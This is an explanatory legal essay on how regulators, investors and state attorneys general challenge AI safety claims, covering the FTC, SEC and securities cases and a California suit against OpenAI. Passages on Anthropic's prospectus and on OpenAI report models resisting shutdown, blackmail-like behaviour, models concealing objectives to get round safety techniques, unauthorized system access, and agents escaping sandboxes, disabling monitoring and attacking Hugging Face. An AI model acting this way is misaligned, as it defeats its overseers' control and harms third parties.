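IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that people used to unlock home security systems. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the company claimed its software had "zero gender or racial bias", had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and was trained on millions of faces. The *Complaint* also alleges that the company claimed its anti-spoofing technology ensured the system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

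IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition and publishes the results. NIST found that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The algorithms were not among the best 100 that NIST had tested as of December 2023, measured by how often they failed to match two images of the same person. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to create variants of those images. It also alleged that the company lacked enough testing to support the claim about photos and videos.

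The claim about bias raised a harder question because people disagree about what bias is. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that equal error rates across groups are not necessarily the best definition, and that other definitions might consider the developer's intentions or how carefully it had tried to avoid disparities. But because IntelliVision had not said which definition it meant, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including that the software makes errors equally often for each group.

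Ferguson now chairs the FTC, and his argument extends to words like "safe" and "aligned". A developer might call a model safe because it refuses dangerous requests, while a customer might reasonably expect that it also won't delete files without permission. A developer that doesn't define the word may need evidence for both meanings. "Safe" on its own may still pass as puffery, but the FTC could more easily challenge "zero bias" because the number made it sound like a measurement.

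The claim about photos and videos was that a safeguard would withstand deliberate attacks, which makes it the closest of the four to an AI safety claim. The FTC objected that the claim was unqualified. No practical amount of testing could have established it, because a single photo that fooled the system would have refuted it.

IntelliVision agreed to an order that, according to the FTC, bars it from making claims about accuracy, lack of bias or resistance to spoofing without competent and reliable testing. The order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

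### False alarms and outside testers

The FTC's case against Evolv was about physical safety. Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that people walk through to enter schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC sued Evolv, alleging that it had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, would be more accurate than metal detectors, and would cut labor costs by 70%. The scanners were in more than 800 schools at the time.

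According to the FTC, a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used the knife to stab a student there. Officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If half of the people scanned set off false alarms, a school with 1,000 students has to search about 500 of them every morning, and the scanner loses much of its advantage over a metal detector.

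AI safeguards involve the same trade-off, because a stricter filter catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Customers can use only one setting at a time, so a developer could mislead people with two accurate numbers by reporting the share of attacks blocked at the strictest setting and the share of legitimate requests blocked at the most lenient one.

The complaint's second count concerned a test report that Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at the University of Southern Mississippi. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

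NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* says that Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanners did relatively well, and that a 52-page version became public after the university sent it to a technology publication by mistake. The longer version showed that the scanners detected most guns but only 58% of knives. Evolv disagreed with the FTC's allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It told NBC that the FTC had not challenged "the core efficacy" of its products, only how the company had described them in past marketing.

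AI developers also cite outside evaluators, who often depend on the developer for access to the model. That dependence doesn't make a statement about the evaluators deceptive, but a developer that calls an evaluation independent should be able to show who chose the tests, who could edit the report and what was left out of the public version. A developer can defend the statement "Outside experts tested this model with our help, and we reviewed their report before publication", though it is less impressive than "independently validated".

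The settlement appears in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), and a federal magistrate judge approved it on December 5, 2024. The order requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for claims about detection, false alarms and several other matters, including "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had run a pilot of at least 30 days, or had added more scanners after using the first ones for over 45 days, presumably because they already knew how well the scanners worked. Buyers of 15 or more scanners could not cancel either.

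### Cases about making money

Most of the FTC's other AI cases have little to do with safety. In September 2024 the agency announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases against companies that had allegedly used AI to deceive people or made deceptive claims about it. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen AI-washing cases brought by the agency from 2024 to May 2026.

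Many of these cases involve promises of easy income. The FTC alleged that Air AI misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much they would earn with its services and about its refund guarantees. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay. Growth Cave told customers that its software would "automate nearly 100%" of the work of setting up an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that customers still had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to potential buyers.

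The "Active Listening" service did not listen to anything. Cox Media Group, one of its sellers, agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms agreed to pay $25,000 each.

The Cox customers were small businesses. By DLA Piper's count, seven of the FTC's eight most recent AI-washing cases as of May 2026, including this one, concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, concludes that the same standards apply even when the buyer is a sophisticated company. The need for evidence is the same, but under the 1983 statement the FTC considers what the audience knows, so a claim that would mislead a parent might not mislead a bank's security team.

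### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews, was one of the five companies in Operation AI Comply. As DiResta explains, the FTC argued both that Rytr gave its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others and that the service was unfair because it produced reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews.

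In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. It decided that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, so the order did nothing for consumers and unduly burdened innovation. It relied on Ferguson's earlier dissent, in which he had warned of "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

DLA Piper points out that the FTC still used the means and instrumentalities theory five months later against the two small firms in the Cox case, because they had supplied Cox with misleading marketing materials. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it gave resellers a slide deck with false statements about the developer's safeguards.

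Under the present Commission, a developer probably doesn't violate Section 5 merely because criminals can use its model to write scam emails, but it may if it advertises that they can't. This gives developers a reason to be careful about what they claim, but it gives those that claim nothing little reason to make their models safer.

### What the FTC can make a company pay

None of the orders against Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado required the company to pay anything. One reason is *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC go straight to federal court to ask for a permanent injunction, and for decades the agency had also used it to obtain refunds for consumers. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an injunction does not include money. It also held that Section 13(b) covers only violations that are happening or about to happen.

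The FTC can still get money for consumers under Section 19, but the process is slow. In an ordinary deception case, it must first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It might not be able to show this for an overconfident claim based on a weak test.

The FTC can seek money in court more directly if a company has broken one of its specific rules, such as the telemarketing and business opportunity rules that covered Air AI's alleged conduct. The FTC has no comparable rule on AI safety claims. A company can also agree to pay in a settlement, as Cox did.

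Holyoak and Ferguson disagreed about whether an injunction could give schools the right to cancel their contracts with Evolv. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but argued that the cancellation right rewrote Evolv's contracts and gave schools what amounted to a refund, which Section 13(b) doesn't allow. She argued that the same reasoning would let the FTC undo a car buyer's purchase of an extended warranty. Ferguson thought the provision was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but within it, because Evolv kept everything it had already received and only had to stop enforcing contracts it had allegedly won by deception.

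No court has settled the disagreement, because Evolv consented to the order. The outcome could matter a good deal to AI developers that sell long contracts to large companies, because losing the right to hold customers to those contracts might cost a developer more than many fines.

The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim, so the company mainly faces legal fees, some embarrassment and up to 20 years under an order. If the company violates a final order, the FTC can seek a civil penalty, and in April 2025 it put the maximum at $53,088 per violation. A developer that had signed an order like Workado's and then made 1,000 unsupported claims could owe up to about $53 million.

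### No case yet against a frontier developer

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any frontier developer over a safety claim. DiResta, Fleischaker and DLA Piper describe AI cases in articles published up to August 2026, but none of this kind. In September 2025 the agency ordered OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and three other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies and didn't accuse any of the companies of deception.

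The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that the FTC isn't interested. The 1984 statement says the agency will request substantiation from companies privately and will rarely disclose an investigation before it ends. The FTC may also have started with other cases for practical reasons, since a 98% accuracy claim backed by the wrong test is much easier to litigate than a hedged paragraph in a system card, and small companies tend to settle.

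The Rytr decision also does not prevent the FTC from challenging unsupported claims about AI. Ferguson supported the complaints against Evolv and IntelliVision, and the Commission approved the Workado order 3-0 under his chairmanship. If a frontier developer advertised that its safeguards block 98% of attacks, but had tested them only on a kind of attack that its customers rarely face, the FTC could bring a case much like the one against Workado.

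## How to judge safety statements made to investors

Investors can recover the money a false statement cost them, which the FTC usually can't do. When a large company's share price falls, those losses can be billions of dollars. What investors have to prove depends mainly on where the developer made the statement. They generally have to prove fraud if it appeared in a launch post or an interview, but not if it appeared in the registration statement for a share sale.

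### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it acted with scienter, and that the statement was connected with a purchase or sale of securities. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The rule also covers private companies, so it applies to what OpenAI tells the funds that invest in it.

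Many cases fail on scienter before any evidence comes out. Since 1995, federal law has required investors to plead facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Suppose a developer says its monitoring has caught every escape by an agent, and it later turns out to have missed two. The innocent explanation is that nobody senior knew. To rebut it, investors would need an internal report or a former employee's account, usually before they can demand the company's documents.

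Reliance is easier to prove for shareholders of a listed company than for investors in a private one. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, courts presume that the market price reflects a listed company's public statements, so an investor who never opened a system card can still sue over a misleading statement in it. Investors in a private company have no market price to rely on, so they must show that they personally relied on the statement.

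When a lie concerns a rare disaster, proving that it caused the investors' loss may be the hardest part. Suppose a developer tells investors that the chance of a catastrophic incident this year is 1%, its own staff privately put it at 3%, and an incident would take $50 off the share price. The lie inflates the price by about $1, which is the difference of two percentage points multiplied by $50. If the incident then happens, shareholders lose the full $50, and they will argue that the lie exposed them to all of it.

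BP's shareholders sued after the Deepwater Horizon spill, claiming the company had misled them. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit refused to let those who had bought before the spill sue as a class. Some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, and the court reasoned that those investors could not claim the whole loss. It did allow a class of people who bought after the explosion, when BP was allegedly understating how much oil was leaking. On this reasoning, investors may find it easier to recover for a lie about an accident that has already happened than for an earlier lie that understated the danger.

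The SEC doesn't have to prove that investors relied on a statement or lost money because of it. For some charges under Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, it only has to prove negligence, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980).

### False statements in a registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought registered shares sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement, or left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The court judges the document as it stood on the day it became effective. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful or sincere.

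Directors, the officers who signed, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are liable too, but they have a defense if they investigated reasonably and believed the statements were true. Anthropic's underwriters include Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, so both banks had a financial reason to ask what evidence supported the company's safety statements, though it is unclear how well a bank can check an alignment test.

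Section 12(a)(2) covers false statements in a prospectus or in oral communications connected with one. The buyer can return the shares to the seller and get the purchase price back with interest, unless the seller shows that it took reasonable care.

Anthropic now faces this liability for a very large sum. On November 20, it announced that its offering had closed after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the shares rose as high as $115.10 on their first day and closed at $81.91 on November 24.

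Section 11 measures an investor's loss from the price paid, capped at the offering price. Someone who paid $115.10 and still held the shares on November 24 had lost $33.19 on each, but only $1.09 of that would count. If the holder of every share had a claim, the total would be about $1.2 billion. Anthropic could reduce that by proving that something other than a misstatement had caused the fall, and Faridi notes that technology shares were falling generally that week. No investor appears to have sued Anthropic over its prospectus so far, and a falling share price is not evidence that the prospectus was false.

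In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a Section 11 plaintiff must have bought shares issued under the registration statement they claim is misleading. This is easy to prove while only registered shares are trading. Once employees and early backers start selling unregistered shares on the same exchange, a new buyer may have no way to tell which kind they bought. Investors in the private placement that Anthropic closed on the same day would probably have to rely on Rule 10b-5.

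### The SEC's AI-washing cases

The SEC's cases about AI have so far mostly concerned small companies that said they had technology they didn't have.

| Company | What it told investors or clients | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | It had not built this capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false, and the firm could not substantiate it | $175,000 penalty |
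| Presto Automation (2025) | Its own AI took drive-through orders and removed the need for human order-takers | Another company's technology ran the early units, and people had to help with most orders on Presto's own version | Order with no penalty |
| Nate (2025) | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | SEC suit and criminal charges against the founder |

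Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because of its financial condition, which suggests that a developer in financial trouble may pay little however misleading its claims were. Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, so the SEC charged them under advertising rules that don't apply to an ordinary AI developer. Presto had been listed on Nasdaq, and the SEC relied on a charge that requires only negligence. Presto is therefore the best guide of the four to how the SEC might treat a listed AI company.

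Federal prosecutors in New York charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, the same day the SEC sued him. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that the app worked without human intervention except in unusual cases, when its automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines were making the purchases. Each charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. That is easier when the alleged rate is effectively zero, because a founder can hardly be mistaken about whether the product works at all, but a safety claim would rarely be so clearly false.

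Private suits have been more common. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities class actions, counted 7 such suits related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Some have survived motions to dismiss. In 2023, a federal court in Ohio let investors proceed against the lender Upstart over specific statements about its AI model's advantages over traditional credit scores, but dismissed claims over vaguer praise as puffery. In January 2025, a New York court allowed claims to proceed against GigaCloud, an online furniture marketplace, over offering documents that allegedly overstated its use of AI.

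Nearly all these cases concern what a company's AI can do, or whether the company used AI at all, but a few come closer to safety. Investors sued Evolv in March 2024, eight months before the FTC did, over its claims about how well its scanners detected weapons. Tesla shareholders alleged that the company and Elon Musk had overstated the safety and abilities of its self-driving software. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed their complaint in September 2024, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans.

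### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The SEC's 2022 settlement with Boeing is probably the closest precedent for a case about AI safety claims, because it concerned a large, solvent company that reassured the public about a dangerous automated system. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

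According to the SEC, Boeing's internal review soon concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue", and the company began redesigning it. About a month after the crash, Boeing issued a press release that its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved. In it, Boeing highlighted parts of an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance, and called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The release didn't mention the safety issue or the redesign.

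In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Some weeks later, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through when regulators certified MCAS. The SEC found that Boeing had by then discovered documents suggesting otherwise. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, neither admitting nor denying the findings. (The SEC's settlement with Vale over its dams, six months later, was for $55.9 million.)

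The SEC charged Boeing with negligence, not with intending to deceive anyone. It had to prove only that the company's reassurances left out what its own engineers had found, not that the plane was unsafe. By the same reasoning, a developer could face charges if it blamed an agent's escape on a contractor's mistake and called its controls as strong as any in the industry while its engineers were rebuilding a monitoring system they had found to be defective.

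The Boeing case is a limited precedent. Boeing settled, so no court decided whether "as safe as any airplane" was puffery, and a judge considering that phrase alone might well have decided it was. The SEC also investigated after two crashes and had the power to demand documents. An AI developer would attract much less attention if its safeguards had a serious flaw but had not yet failed in public. The $200 million penalty was only a little more than a day's revenue for Boeing, so it would not by itself deter a company of that size from misleading investors to protect its sales.

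### When a risk factor protects the company

SEC rules require a company selling shares to describe the main risks of investing in it. These risk factors protect the company by disclosing facts that a plaintiff could otherwise say were omitted, and by making optimistic forecasts less misleading, because a reasonable investor reads the forecast and the warning together. The statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements doesn't cover an initial public offering, but courts apply a similar judge-made doctrine, under which specific warnings can defeat a claim over a forecast. Generic warnings offer little protection. For example, a warning that "AI involves risks" wouldn't protect a developer that knew its agents had been breaking into other companies' systems.

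A warning about a risk can mislead investors if the problem already exists, as the Massey ruling showed. The leading decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2018, Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data, and staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would probably attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued, and the Ninth Circuit let their claims proceed in 2021. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

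Facebook warned in its risk factors that people could misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business, although it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused it. Facebook argued that the warning was accurate because the harm to its business had not yet occurred. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the misuse had occurred and investors would have thought it hadn't. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. The SEC had already obtained $100 million from Facebook in 2019 over similar statements.

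Other courts have been more lenient toward companies. In 2015, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, rejected a claim over food-safety warnings by Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. It reasoned that risk factors concern the future, so readers learn little from them about the present. The Ninth Circuit's view seems closer to how people read, since someone told that a bridge might crack will assume that it hasn't cracked yet. The disagreement matters less for the leading AI developers, because investors can often sue a company in its home state and most of these developers are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

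### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic's S-1 is the most detailed statement yet of what an AI developer thinks could go wrong. Its risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Nolan puts the figure at about 94 pages. The section has 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

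Much of Anthropic's S-1 describes things that have already happened, which matters more than its length and is the best protection against a case like Facebook's. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the company's safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The filing also acknowledges that Anthropic's most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. According to Mills, it adds that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

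Mills also reports that the company disclosed that four models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. An investor who read this could hardly claim later that Anthropic had presented a breakout as only theoretical.

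Some other passages are more open to legal challenge. Nolan quotes a warning that models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". No public evidence shows that Anthropic's researchers had already concluded by November 18 that this ability had declined. If they had, "may" would present an actual decline as only a possibility, which is the kind of wording that got Facebook into trouble.

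The account of the four models could also lead to a half-truth claim. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In an earlier assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, seemed to do unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it could not find a single root cause. The two statements are consistent, since a model can be reckless while doing exactly what it was asked to do. But the statement to investors is more reassuring when read without the assessment. Anthropic would probably answer that the assessment was already public and also reported improvement across its production models.

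Critics think the S-1 still understates the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. The passage on catastrophe says that people inside and outside the company have raised "concerns". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more bluntly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. An investor might argue that the S-1 should include his estimate.

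That argument would probably fail. Amodei's estimate was already public, and it is an opinion about AI in general, not about Anthropic's products. Materiality is also a problem, because an investor can't avoid human extinction by buying a different company's shares. At the $1.75 trillion valuation Anthropic reached on its first day of trading, a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $175 billion, but it does little to help an investor decide whether Anthropic is a better investment than the alternatives. A smaller disaster that ruined only Anthropic would matter much more to that choice. Securities law therefore does more to reveal risks to the company than risks to the world. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for its limited discussion of risks to the world, which a prospectus isn't designed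 to cover.

The S-1 also warns that Anthropic could become unaware of what is happening in its own operations, because its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. Even if a model hid a problem from everyone at the company, Anthropic could still be liable under Section 11 for a false assurance in the registration statement.

### Comparing the prospectus with the marketing

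A plaintiff who uses a candid prospectus to challenge a company's marketing needs a statement from each about the same subject, made around the same time, and some evidence of what the company knew.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. About a month later, Anthropic called its safeguards incomplete in its S-1. Both descriptions can be true, because the strongest safeguards in an industry can still have gaps. A plaintiff would do better to ask which rivals Anthropic had compared itself with, and how.

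What Amodei said on the first day of trading is harder to reconcile with the filing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he promised "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, most of Anthropic's plan for a slowdown depends on the rest of the industry joining in, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. An investor or customer who heard only the promise would think Anthropic was willing to slow down alone.

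Amodei may well have meant the promise when he made it, which would defeat most legal claims over it. His description of what Anthropic had already done is easier to test. He told CNBC that AI progress was like a car that had been going 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and that with pacing Anthropic had in effect chosen to drive at 90. The same ABC News article cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Taken literally, that would be about 120 miles an hour. No court would hold him to the metaphor, but a company that gave an actual figure for how much it had slowed down would be making a claim about the present and would need records to support it.

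When an investor bought the stock affects which law applies. The people who bought at $83 had agreed to do so before Amodei spoke on November 19, so his remarks can't have misled them into buying. Those who bought on the exchange afterwards could sue only under Rule 10b-5, where they would have to prove scienter. Faridi reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders sold nearly $2 billion of stock in the offering, and these buyers might cite this because courts sometimes treat large insider sales as evidence of a motive to deceive. The sales would be weak evidence here, because the prospectus disclosed them and the founders kept control of the company.

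The prospectus also makes claims about governance that bear on safety. On the cover, Anthropic describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and says an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally have the power to elect a majority of the board. According to the same page, the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If a future advertisement said that independent trustees control Anthropic, readers could find the missing qualifications in the prospectus.

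A warning in the prospectus wouldn't necessarily excuse misleading advertising, since few customers will read it.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker xAI, went public before Anthropic did. It filed its registration statement on May 20, 2026 and raised $75 billion at $135 a share in June, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Section 11 therefore covers any safety statement about the chatbot Grok in the registration statement. But investors bought SpaceX for its rockets and satellites as well as its AI, so a false statement about a chatbot's safeguards might not be material to them, whereas a similar statement by Anthropic probably would be.

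OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1 and had not decided when to go public (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It does not appear to have published a filing since. The draft creates no liability under Section 11 because that section applies only once a registration statement takes effect. However, Rule 10b-5 already covers what OpenAI tells investors who buy its shares privately.

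If OpenAI goes public, it will have to decide how to describe the July attack on Hugging Face and the other times it lost control of its agents. A risk factor warning only that its agents "could" break into another company's systems would be very hard to defend after *Facebook*.

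## How state attorneys general bring a deception case over AI safety

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software summarizes patient records for hospital doctors. At least four large Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which suggests that its summaries almost never contained a dangerous invented fact. Texas alleged that the figure was probably wrong and might have misled the hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported the rate accurately.

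To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, and the result would still depend on who decided which errors were severe. Texas does not appear to have published its own rate, so doctors can't learn from the settlement how often the software makes things up.

Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, whenever it advertises a figure like this, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor check it. It must also warn customers about harmful uses of the product that it knows or reasonably should know about. Texas obtained these light terms without an AI statute, using its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a 1973 law about ordinary consumer sales. A frontier developer that advertises a very low rate of harmful answers could likewise have to define "harmful" and explain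 how it calculated the rate.

### What an attorney general has to prove

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws define deception much as Section 5 of the FTC Act does. In many states, including California, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the company knew its claim was false, or that any particular customer relied on it or lost money. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, has to prove scienter, reliance and loss.

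Suppose a developer's website says that staff watch every test of a new model, but nobody watches on weekends. The marketing team believed the claim, and no customer remembers reading it. An investor who sued for fraud over the claim would almost certainly lose, but an attorney general could still win a deception case.

Some states consider the company's state of mind. Colorado generally requires its attorney general to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Florida can collect civil penalties only for willful violations, but its statute counts a violation as willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

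State law can also follow federal law in ways that help a developer. Under Florida's statute, courts must give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which an AI system's wrong answers would not be deceptive by themselves. If the FTC adopts that policy, OpenAI could cite it in Florida.

States can also obtain money more easily than the FTC, because they can usually seek civil penalties for a first violation. Texas and Florida allow up to $10,000 per violation, and California allows up to $2,500 under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

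### How subpoenas help

An attorney general's most useful power is probably the investigative subpoena, which they can use to demand a company's documents before anyone has filed a suit. Investors who sue usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can get documents.

In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the states asked for records on OpenAI's advertising, its treatment of minors and older people, and the chatbot's "sycophancy", or tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect its customers (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). A state can use records like these to compare a company's advertising with its internal measurements.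 For example, if OpenAI had told parents that ChatGPT responds carefully to distressed teenagers, an internal test showing that it often agrees with their delusions would be strong evidence of deception.

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to more demands. In August, a group of attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks". They said an agent had left notes explaining how other agents could escape the company's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. The letter seems to take these examples from press reports that cite unnamed sources, so the states would need OpenAI's own records to prove them.

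Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over what it called the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) places the investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. To win on deception, Alabama would eventually have to identify something OpenAI said or misleadingly left out.

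### The three prongs of California's UCL

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bars business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these is enough for a violation. The attorney general, district attorneys and the lawyers for some cities and counties can enforce it.

A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, so the state doesn't have to prove fraud in the ordinary sense.

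A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it violates another law. The UCL "borrows" that law, so the attorney general can seek UCL penalties even if the borrowed law has no penalties of its own. For example, an AI agent's attack on another company's servers might violate California's computer crime statute. But that statute generally covers people who act knowingly, and no court seems to have decided whether a developer knowingly accesses a server that its agent broke into without instructions.

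California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to consumers. Some weigh the harm it causes against its usefulness, some ask whether it offends the policy behind a particular law, and some ask whether it causes substantial injury that people could not reasonably have avoided. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack that resulted from a test it didn't know about. A developer would answer that testing dangerous abilities has large benefits, because someone has to find out what a model can do before the public gets it.

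Only the fraudulent prong specifically concerns misleading people, so California could win based on OpenAI's conduct even if it lost every argument about the company's statements.

In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that companies have no right to a jury in a case under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), even when the government seeks penalties, so a judge will decide the case. That may help a state whose case depends on comparing technical documents, but it also means the state can't present an alarming story to a jury.

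### The assurances at issue in *People v. OpenAI*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells the models. California claims that they violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and created a public nuisance.

In its deception claim, California compares OpenAI's public assurances with what it alleges was happening inside the company. Most of the pairs below come from the complaint's introduction. The allegation about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. Xinhua reported the figure of 27 incidents. A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing software.

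| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage | Hundreds of agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
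| Its safeguards included robust monitoring | It failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting |
| It disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing | It told investigators about more than 80 |

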